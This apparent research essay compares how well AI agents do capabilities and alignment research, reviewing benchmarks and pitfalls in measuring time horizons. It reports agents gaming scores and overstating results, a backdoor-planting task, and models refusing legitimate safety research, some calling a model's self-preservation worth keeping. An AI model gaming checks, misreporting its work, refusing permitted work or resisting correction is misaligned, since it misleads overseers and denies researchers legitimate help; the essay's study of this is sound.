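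In another experiment, agents had a fixed amount of computing power for trial runs with smaller models before submitting a method for training language models. Like human researchers, they could choose how to use it. Most of the agents did worse with this freedom, and only GPT-5.4 improved. Lyu and colleagues concluded that agents are weak both at thinking of methods and at deciding which experiments to run.

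In October 2026, Epoch AI set agents the even harder task of inventing a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's best effort achieved 15% of the technique's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the technique did better but still fell short of its full gain.

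These results come from a single invention, so they can't show how often agents would match human researchers on other inventions. They also don't establish how long the task takes humans. The researchers who invented the technique may have tried many ideas first, and the months spent on a successful paper don't show how long a typical researcher would need to find something equally good.

Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (November 2026) covers more problems, with 25 machine-learning research challenges. It reports that five models fell below the target on this set. The models had 12 hours for each challenge and had to design their own experiments and measures of success.

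### Open-ended research

Some research questions have no numerical score for an agent to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduced "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of a good but unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't have read the answer.

Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to work on research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the people who wrote the papers rejected both results. A second model with different agent software failed in the same ways.

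An episode limit would have made very little difference to these agents, because they didn't produce an answer even in six days. The limit would matter more for a slightly better agent that could answer such questions in six days but not in one. The study used only two papers, too few to show how close agents are to that point. In June 2026, METR similarly concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D" for leading AI projects lasting several weeks.

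### What each benchmark can contribute

To measure a time horizon in capabilities research, a benchmark needs human times and tasks that the best agents can't yet do. Automatic scoring makes it cheaper to run, though it also limits the kinds of research it can cover. Its tasks should also be specific to improving AI systems:

| Benchmark | Human times | Automatic scoring | Room at the top | Specific to capabilities research |
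|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Yes, from eight-hour attempts | Yes | Probably little at METR's pass marks | Mostly |
| MLE-bench | Only estimates, in three bands | Yes | Some, mainly in harder competitions | No, mostly general machine learning |
| MLS-Bench | No | Yes | Yes, for the models tested | Partly |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Estimated hours per 1% gain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epoch AI's training-method test | No, compares agents with one human method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
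| Shadow evaluations | No, compares agents with a finished paper | No | Yes | Depends on the papers |

Only the NanoGPT speedrun has useful data in every column, but it is a single problem and its human times are very uncertain. MLS-Bench would be a good place to collect more human times, because its tasks are already narrow and come with working code. Its smaller version has 30 tasks across all 12 areas and takes about a day to run on four GPUs, so the main expense would be paying qualified people to attempt the tasks.

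## Tests of alignment research and what they leave unmeasured

Several tests from 2026 measure how well AI does alignment research. In some, a model only judges proposals or arguments. In others, agents invent methods, run experiments and receive a score. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work on making a particular AI system more aligned. The tests cover a little of each type.

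### Choosing between research proposals

TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) tests whether a model, given two proposals for safety research, can pick the one that experienced researchers prefer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) started with 93 human-written proposals for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer what question might have prompted each proposal. They then discarded vague questions and added some of their own, which left 45, and Opus 4.6 wrote 135 new proposals to answer them. One of the questions is what research would help when a model's defences score well on benchmarks but new kinds of attack still get through.

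Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, with four raters for each question. The raters gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and described their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the researchers discussed the proposals, Baig and colleagues compared each one's preferences with those of two others who had rated the same proposals, and found that they matched 53% of the time, little better than chance. After the discussions, agreement with researchers from the other pair was 49% overall, but 68% where the researcher felt strongly confident. Recordings of the discussions show that 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about what would work, 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and 17% from one researcher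 misreading the proposal.

Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one was in 40 of the 166 remaining pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

The estimate of human performance on these pairs used one randomly chosen score per proposal, from researchers who had not discussed that proposal with the person whose preference set the answer. The proposal with the higher score matched the answer 77% of the time. A stricter check, using only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

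Claude Fable 5 chose correctly 60% of the time, the best result of any model. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. The 95% confidence intervals extend about ten points either way, so Fable 5's interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because many pairs share a proposal.

Some of the errors had little to do with research judgment. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, though Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. Models also favoured whichever proposal better answered the question, although the instructions told raters not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, it was right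 on about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss their judgments while the models could not, and that the researchers agreed better than chance only after doing so. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. He did not think a staged discussion between models would add much, because a reasoning model should be able to use the same computing time more efficiently by itself. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

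TASTE can't produce a time horizon, because it tests a single judgment that always takes about the same time. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate the 15 proposals for five questions and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Without tasks of different lengths, the results can't show whether success falls as tasks get longer. Opus 4.6 modelled its proposals on fellowship projects that take one or two people four months, but nobody carried out the proposed projects. TASTE therefore treats the proposal that a researcher preferred as the right answer, which may not be the one that would have led to better research.

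People also do too poorly on the task for their times to be a useful yardstick. Guessing gives the right answer half the time, so if a model either knows the answer or guesses, an accuracy of 60% means that it knew 20% of the answers. By the same reasoning, the researchers' accuracy of 77% means that they knew only 54%.

### Judging arguments

Conceptual research has its own tests. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning about questions that experiments can't settle. The largest, worth 60% of the index, compares a model's ratings with experts' ratings of 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and risks from AI. Another 20% depends on whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever considers "A and B" more probable than A alone. The remaining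 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, about situations where someone can predict the model's behaviour or where it interacts with copies of itself.

Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6. A model that guessed would score 0, and Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible score is about 91, because the experts' ratings contain some noise. Opus 5 was near chance on TASTE, while Fable 5, which did best on TASTE, scored below Opus 5 on the index. TASTE is too noisy for this contrast to be strong evidence, but skill at judging arguments about AI risk may not carry over to judging plans for experiments. Like TASTE, the index is limited as a measure of time horizon because it rates answers to short questions, not work of different lengths.

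### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem, in which a strong model is trained on labels from a weaker one. In the report *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to train the strong model from these labels. In the main task, the strong model predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

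The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

performance gap recovered = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and s is the strong model's accuracy after training on only the weak teacher's labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap, so it scores 0.75.

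Each agent had its own workspace, and all the agents shared a forum and a code store. They could send predictions to a separate server for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting training examples, but no fixed procedure.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. One of their unusual methods, which scored 0.75, checked whether the weak teacher gave the same label to examples that the strong model represented similarly. It used this and other signs of a reliable label to choose half of the examples, and trained only on those.

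The result does not show how long the task takes people. The researchers were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in at most 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. Since nobody reached 0.97 by hand, that score could take people 200 hours or 2,000. If the pass mark were 0.23, the task would be at most 112 hours long, but the agents passed that mark early on.

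The methods transferred only partly to new problems. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging computer code. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, but the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. That method had scored 0.78 on the original task, so the trial doesn't show how well the best method would have worked.

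The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. Because the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, one agent told the strong model to choose it regardless of what the teacher said. Agents working on code ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Others tried many random seeds (the numbers that set the random elements of training) and kept whichever scored best. Some worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose.

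Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this. Capping submissions stopped it only when the cap was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. They disqualified the entries they caught, but those entries would have counted as successes in a pass rate calculated from raw scores.

### Reducing ten alignment failures

The agents that Chen and colleagues set to work on alignment failures had a broader task. Each failure had three to five public benchmarks that the agents tried to improve and another that they never saw. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August 2026 version of their paper, report these results:

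| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the agents' best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when someone disguises it | 67% |
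| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Does harm or secretly acquires resources for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
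| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The last column measures how far training moved the small model from its original score towards a perfect one:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of this figure across the benchmarks, so a method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's performance on tests of knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

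For comparison, 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures, and the study team turned each idea into code and tested it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9 hours), or up to 32 hours of agent time.

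The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had one try and never saw a score, while the agents tested about 150 methods for each failure and learned from the results. Choosing the best of many noisy scores also inflates the top score. If 150 methods were all equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of three points, the best would still appear to be about eight points better than average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the human ideas closed an average of 20% of the gap, while the agents' winning methods closed an average of 85% over several runs. Much of this apparent advantage comes from comparing the agents' best methods with the average human idea, since Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

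The agents' methods improved the small models on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues ran a separate audit with Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another through conversation. The trained models behaved better than the originals for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. By contrast, improving a single benchmark did not lead to methods that worked more widely.

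Human guidance made little difference in Chen and colleagues' study, where 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea and 30 that started from the agents' own ideas reached similar scores. Wen and colleagues, however, found that giving agents different starting directions helped a great deal, because otherwise they quickly settled on the same few approaches. The results may differ because of how much people already know about each problem. Chen and colleagues' agents mostly refined published methods for well-studied faults. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one known technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

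Every cycle of work in these experiments was a fresh session, so they also offer evidence about dividing research into short episodes. Removing the forum where agents shared results reduced the gap closed on sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature survey reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Shared notes may therefore allow work to continue across sessions. However, each comparison rests on single runs, and the two starting figures differ by 6.1 percentage points, about as much as the drop from removing the forum.

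In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. This comes closer to what Cotton-Barratt calls direct alignment work. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score, so Petri could not be an independent check. The score also covers only ten failures, while Anthropic's full training must address many more.

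### Agents that chase the score

Of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues found, 26 involved an agent resubmitting the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. In August 2026, another team of alignment researchers examined three of its own runs and saw the same behavior. In each run, four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard for up to about 16 hours, with up to a couple of hundred submissions. The researchers occasionally copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve.

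In one run, the agents had to teach a model combinations of invented concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a rival, and another had begun tuning its method directly against the hidden test. A third had decided that the hidden test was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions.

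The most successful run had a faulty score. The task was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, that further training would not remove. The agents reached the top score almost immediately, then devised harder tests for themselves and used them to develop a better method. They did much the same when the researchers repeated the run. The researchers suspect that the agents turned to the purpose of the task once they could no longer raise their score.

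The third task had no objective score. Agents had to gather evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions and write a blog post about it, which a language model graded. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents worked out that the grades varied at random, so they kept resubmitting the same text. They continued even after the researchers stepped in and asked for good science. A second run, with a different Claude model and more time, ended the same way and with the same main piece of evidence.

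One agent in the second run did start gathering new data after a restart cleared its memory of the earlier work, then went back to trying to raise its score once it lost first place. If restarts often have this effect, short episodes could improve this kind of research, but one agent is weak evidence for this. The three runs were also chosen as examples, so they can't show how common any of these behaviours are.

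If a time-horizon study used the highest grade on a task like the blog post, it could count a lucky agent as successful. Repeating the task might not reveal the problem, because the agents failed in the same way each time.

### Why none of these tests yields a time horizon

METR's formula gives absurd time horizons when applied to these results. On TASTE, a researcher took about 20 minutes to compare two proposals. If Fable 5 could answer 20% of the comparisons without guessing and the slope was 0.6, its horizon would be about 4 minutes. In the study of alignment failures, the agents passed all seven tasks if each failure counts as an eight-hour task and the best human idea is the pass mark. That result is unlikely unless their true success rate was at least 65%. Their horizon would then be above 16 hours, about 250 times as long as the TASTE horizon.

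Neither number measures the length of the alignment research tasks an agent can complete. The first comes from a task that people often get wrong. The second comes from treating an untested idea as eight hours of finished research and giving the agents about 150 attempts to beat it.

Measuring a time horizon requires timed human attempts at tasks of several lengths, from perhaps half an hour to several days, and no public suite of safety research tasks appears to have these. METR draws its timed tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its newer evaluation-design task does not cover a range of lengths. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) points out that companies already have benchmarks for automating capabilities research and urges the AI safety community to build more of its own.

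*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests people and models under nearly the same conditions, although most of its tasks belong to capabilities research. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight secret tasks, which include making models resist adversarial prompts. The person or model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate Claude agent writes all the code. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor and 120 hours of elapsed time.

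Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much computing time a model needs to match the best expert. If the expert reaches a score after 40 hours of computing and the model reaches it after 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But computing time includes only the hours when the processor is busy. An expert who thinks for a day and then runs a one-hour experiment has used one hour, so the multiplier can't be converted into a time horizon.

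In the same runs, the rate of progress depends heavily on the measure used. The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up. A study that used one measure for safety research and the other for capabilities research could find a large difference in progress where there was none.

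Refusals also complicate measurement. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the results as missing. Fable 5 refused some questions in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, so Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5's answers instead. Safety research may prompt more refusals than capabilities research because it often involves writing attacks or making a model misbehave on purpose. Counting refusals as failures would shorten the measured horizon for safety research, even if the model could do the work.

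The tests compare as follows on the features that matter for a time horizon:

| Test | Human times | Automatic scoring | Room at the top | Specific to safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | About ten minutes per proposal, with no range of lengths | Yes, against researchers' preferences | Yes | Yes |
| Conceptual Reasoning Index | No | Yes, partly against experts' ratings | Some | Partly, includes general philosophy and decision theory |
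| Weak-to-strong supervision | Two people for seven days, tuning known methods | Yes | Little on the main task, more on code | Mostly |
| Ten alignment failures | Up to eight hours for an untested idea | Yes, sometimes by a language model | Little for reward hacking, plenty for sycophancy | Mostly |
| TasteVal | Computing time only | Yes | Yes | No, mostly capabilities research |

The tests with automatic scores may also be unrepresentative of alignment research. None includes combining evidence into an estimate of risk, which Bowkis and colleagues single out, and none covers an agent's work from choosing a question to defending a conclusion.

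The ten alignment failures would be the easiest place to start collecting human times, because Chen and colleagues have released their code and benchmarks. Researchers could work under the same rules as the agents and see their scores as they went. Recording when each person first closed 20%, 40% or 60% of the gap would turn one problem into tasks of several lengths. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, ten attempts of 40 hours each would cost $60,000, plus computing.

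## Whether scores on the two kinds of task can be compared

Timing people on safety and capabilities tasks would give each field a horizon, but the two horizons might not be comparable. The difficulty is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring problems in the choice of tasks and scoring that undermined the conclusions researchers drew.

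Nguyen and Fithian suggest five questions to ask of any time horizon:

- Do the tasks represent real work?
- Is one number enough to describe a task's difficulty, and one to describe an AI's ability?
- Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and did someone measure it well?
- Does human time predict whether an AI succeeds?
- Do equal ratios of human time represent equal gains in ability?

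Their analysis of METR's tasks deals with the last two questions and assumes that the answer to the others is yes. That assumption isn't safe when comparing safety research with capabilities research.

### Sorting and choosing the tasks

Much AI research serves both safety and capabilities research. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can stop it from giving dangerous advice and also makes it a better product. Interpretability can expose deception or show why a training method works. Evaluations of research agents are also useful to both fields.

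In June 2026, Anthropic had to decide which AI research to restrict when it limited Claude Fable 5's help with developing leading language models. The passage of Anthropic's documentation quoted by Willison (2026) gives three examples of restricted work: pre-training systems, software for training across many machines, and chip design. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects that the boundary between this work and other AI research, including many kinds of safety research, is unclear.

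The effect of unclear labels depends on the kind of mistake. If a share m of the tasks in each set belongs in the other, and the misplaced tasks are otherwise typical, the measured difference in success rates is

measured difference = (1 − 2m) · true difference

If a quarter of the tasks in each set belonged in the other, the study would find only half the true difference between the two kinds of task. Sorting can also exaggerate a difference. If someone files all the engineering that serves both purposes under capabilities, the tasks left under safety are mostly conceptual, and agents may do worse on conceptual work in either field.

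Researchers can limit the problem by having several people sort the tasks by a written rule before they see any results. They can then calculate the gap three times, once with the disputed tasks counted as safety, once with them counted as capabilities, and once with them left out. If the same field scores higher each time, the disputed labels are not the cause of its lead.

A harder problem is that tasks usually enter benchmarks because someone can grade them. A set of safety tasks chosen this way may contain only the safety work that most resembles capabilities work. Suppose an agent has a horizon of eight hours on gradable work and one hour on other work in both fields, and that gradable work makes up 80% of capabilities research and 40% of safety research. With METR's average slope, the agent would succeed at 56% of four-hour tasks in capabilities and 40% in safety. A benchmark of only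 gradable tasks would show 65% in both.

If safety research has more work that is hard to grade, leaving such work out of the benchmark makes the gap between the two horizons look smaller than it is. If the benchmark omits just as much important capabilities work, such as deciding which new approach deserves a year's effort, both horizons will be too long but the comparison may be fair. Researchers could estimate how much of each field the scores describe by sampling tasks from what people in that field did last month, including tasks they can't yet grade, and reporting what share of the sample the benchmark covers.

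### What an hour of human work means

Two tasks that take a person the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on a desktop computer, 76% of the tasks rated hard for people were also hard for agents, but so were 44% of those rated easy. Agents failed at short, routine tasks that required precise timing or checking what was on the screen.

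Research has similar mismatches. A person might need two days to read a thousand conversations and mark the deceptive ones, while an agent could do it in minutes. The same person might need only an hour to think of an experiment that distinguishes deception from confusion, which an agent might not manage at all. A safety suite would therefore produce a long horizon if it were full of reading tasks and a short one if it were full of short, difficult design tasks. Matching safety and capabilities tasks by activity as well as by length removes much of this bias.

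Whether the remaining difference is a bias depends on the question. If agents fail more two-hour tasks in safety research than in capabilities research, the shorter horizon is correct, and is the right one for estimating how much would be lost under a two-hour episode limit. The only mistake would be to conclude that agents are less intelligent when they work on safety. A ratio of hours can differ greatly from a ratio of ability, as Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows.

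The task times may also be more accurate for one kind of task than the other. In METR's suite, 29% of the task times are estimates, according to Nguyen and Fithian. If a study timed people on its capabilities tasks but guessed the length of its safety tasks, consistently guessing too high or too low would look like a difference between the fields.

*BRIDGE* (2026) describes a way to estimate human times without new human studies. It estimates each task's difficulty from how well models do on it, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. This could help to spot implausible times within one field, but it would invalidate a comparison between fields. If agents were unusually bad at safety tasks, their failures would raise the estimates of how long those tasks take people. The agents' safety horizon would then look longer, which could hide the weakness that the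 study was meant to detect.

Some conceptual work is hard to time because it has no agreed finishing point. One person might spend an hour on whether a training method encourages scheming, while another might spend three years and still have doubts. As with RE-Bench, an eight-hour deadline would make it an eight-hour task only because the organisers chose that number. Asking experts whether the answer is complete may not help, because TASTE's raters often disagreed about much simpler choices.

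A better approach is to give different people two, eight or forty hours to answer the same question, then have graders compare their answers with an agent's without knowing who wrote which. If the agent's answer is about as good as the typical eight-hour answer, eight hours is a reasonable description of its level on that question. This works only if graders prefer the answers that took longer. If they can't tell two-hour answers from forty-hour ones, human time is not a usable scale for that work, and researchers should report that instead of a horizon.

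### Pass marks

Measuring a time horizon also requires deciding what counts as success, and partial success is worth more in some kinds of work than in others. In METR's task of making a program 30 times faster, an agent that makes it 15 times faster falls well short of the target but still produces something useful. By contrast, half of a convincing argument that a model is safe is no reason to deploy it.

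The difference comes from how the parts combine. Suppose a speed-up consists of ten independent improvements and a safety argument consists of ten steps, all of which have to be correct. If each part has a 90% chance of being right, the agent will on average deliver nine of the ten improvements, but the whole safety argument will have about a 35% chance of being correct (0.9^10).

Grading safety arguments strictly and speed-ups leniently would shorten the measured horizon in safety research, even if the agent did each part of the work equally well in both fields. Giving partial credit in both fields would overstate the horizon in safety research, because an agent could earn many points there without producing an argument that anyone could rely on.

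The fairest option may be to base the pass mark in each field on human performance. An agent could pass a task by matching the typical result of a qualified person who had the full time, as judged by graders who do not know whose work they are grading. Even if the marks are equally difficult to reach, the results may not be equally valuable. If typical human safety arguments are not good enough to justify deploying a model, an agent could pass every task without producing an argument that is good enough.

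### Differential item functioning

Educational testers have a method for finding questions that are unfair to some test-takers. Differential item functioning means that equally able test-takers do unequally well on an item, such as an exam question, because of something other than the ability tested. For example, a question about cricket scores may be meant to test arithmetic but be easier for pupils who know how cricket works. These invented pass rates show what this would look like:

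| Pupils' general ability in arithmetic | Know cricket | Don't know cricket | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40% | 20% | 2.67 |
| Higher | 80% | 60% | 2.67 |

The Mantel-Haenszel test divides pupils into bands of similar ability, compares the odds of success for pupils who know cricket and those who don't within each band, and combines the resulting odds ratios. Comparing the two groups without these bands would prove nothing, because one group might be better at arithmetic. A combined ratio near 1 means that the question is about equally hard for pupils of similar ability in both groups, and here the ratio is 2.67.

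*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to results from 81 models on 398 prompts from HarmBench, a set of prompts meant to get models to do something harmful. After matching OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their overall tendency to refuse, the paper found 13 prompts to which the two companies' models responded differently. However, HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. When the paper matched the models separately on each type, only one prompt still showed a difference.

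The result suggests, but doesn't prove, that much of the apparent difference between the developers came from combining unlike behaviours in one score. Matching models within a narrow category can also hide a real difference in that category. The sample was also small, with 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, many of them closely related.

Stewart and colleagues also compared closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service, with open-weight models. The closed models averaged 0.78 and the open ones 0.51, yet no prompt stood out after matching. Average scores can therefore differ widely without any sign that individual items are unfair.

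The method compares two groups of test-takers, so it needs adapting to compare safety tasks with capabilities tasks. Researchers could treat people and AI agents as the two groups, match them by their success on ordinary software tasks, and then look for research tasks on which the agents do worse than the matched people. If most of these were safety tasks, researchers might find the reason in the agents' logs. Reluctance to write attacks would suggest that the test is unfair, while repeated reasoning errors would suggest a real weakness.

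Another way is to give an agent the same task twice, stating a different purpose each time. For example, the agent could search a model for the components that track whether a statement is true, once to build a lie detector and once to improve the model's accuracy. Since the work is identical, any consistent difference in success must come from the stated purpose. This test works only for tasks that plausibly serve both fields.

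Features of a task that seem unimportant can have large effects on how hard it is for a model. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' answers to the same questions in English and other languages. An average of 48% of the questions in MGSM, a set of school maths problems, were unusually easy or hard in the other language, compared with 32% in MMLU, a set of exam questions. Across both sets, the average shift was about 22 percentage points for a question that a model would otherwise have an even chance of answering correctly.

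Those shifts were upward for some questions and downward for others, so they partly cancel out in a total score. If an irrelevant feature of safety tasks consistently reduced an agent's success rate from 50% to 28%, the agent's measured horizon would be a third of its true length, assuming METR's average slope.

The language example also shows the method's main weakness. A model may really be worse at mathematics in Swahili, in which case it is unclear what "equally able" means. Similarly, if agents are worse at safety research and researchers match them on a total score that includes safety tasks, the matching will hide part of the real gap. The matching tasks therefore have to come from outside both fields. Even then, the test can only identify suspicious tasks, and people still have to work out what is wrong with them.

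### Training and elicitation

Developers train models most heavily on work that a program can check, so agents have practised tasks like capabilities engineering much more than weighing evidence about deception. This probably lengthens their time horizon in capabilities research, which fits METR's finding that models show worse judgment where feedback is slow or unclear.

An advantage gained through practice is real unless it helps only on benchmarks, in which case it is a bias. To measure how much shortcuts distort scores, Shao and colleagues subtract the score an agent gets without a shortcut from the score it gets with one. Where they could make the comparison, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00, and full marks on a task such as their sorting problem is 1. Capabilities research has more public benchmarks with published solutions, so shortcuts may inflate its scores more. Using new,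 private tasks in both fields is the best protection against this inflation.

The result also depends on elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and computing budget used to bring out an agent's best performance. While building their agents for weak-to-strong supervision, Wen and colleagues found that a fixed sequence of steps worked worse than no prescribed workflow. Agents given fixed steps rushed from an idea to a full experiment, while agents without a prescribed workflow first ran small tests of the assumptions behind the idea. Giving the agents a long list of specific ideas in advance also worked much worse than giving them vague directions.

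These findings come from development runs, not a full experiment, but they show how easily a study could underestimate an agent. Software designed for fixing code may push an agent towards early, visible progress, which could suit capabilities engineering better than investigating why a model behaves strangely. A fair study would put equal effort into improving the set-up for each field, using practice tasks that don't appear in the test.

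### Refusals

How much refusals shorten a safety horizon depends on how common they are. Suppose an agent's true horizon is eight hours, its slope is 0.6 and it refuses some share of tasks regardless of their length. If the study counts refusals as failures, it will find these horizons:

| Share of tasks refused | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 8 hours |
| 10% | 6 hours 11 minutes |
| 20% | 4 hours 26 minutes |
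| 40% | 1 hour 15 minutes |

If the agent refused 50% of tasks, it would have no 50% horizon, because it would complete fewer than half the tasks at every length. It would lose its 80% horizon once it refused 20%.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, came close to testing the same work done for two different purposes. They placed models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and varied the purpose of the research while keeping the activities the same, such as writing training data or summarising experiments. The general research aims included better mathematics and fewer tool-use errors. The safety aims included making a model less inclined to resist being replaced, or less likely to report its users to the authorities without good reason.

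Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused the safety research far more often than the general research. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less. In some refusals, the model objected to the aim itself, for example by claiming that a model's self-preservation was worth keeping. In others, it said it should not take part in its own training, or that people should approve such broad changes.

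However, Souly and colleagues chose the safety aims because they had seen them provoke unusual behaviour in earlier versions of the models, so refusal rates for ordinary safety research would probably be lower. But models also refused requests in the researchers' own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text because the text described deception tests. On another project, Sonnet 4.5 agreed to help after a researcher added a page explaining why the work mattered, but Opus 4.5 still refused.

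Explaining a request doesn't always make a model less likely to refuse it. In a small experiment on Claude and Gemini models from 2024 and 2025, *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* found that the phrase raised some models' refusal rates on a harmless rewriting task. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that telling models they had permission did not reliably reduce refusals of legitimate computer-security work, and may have increased them.

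Newer models appear to refuse more selectively. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested models on requests for several kinds of research on AI behaviour, some of it distressing for the AI systems under study. Only Kimi ever refused or changed the experiments rated most valuable for safety, such as putting a model under pressure to see whether it cheats, and it did so less than 1% of the time. Claude always declined to train a model to report that it was content, which the study considered of little value for safety. A research purpose did reduce refusals in this study, as Claude's refusal rate rose from about 16% to 51% when the user said that an experiment was not for research.

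So refusals may now have little effect on the results of a suite of mainstream alignment tasks. They could still affect results on tasks about security or dangerous knowledge, where the provider's filters may block requests before the model can respond. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how agents judge biological risks, providers' filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction of the runs tested the agents.

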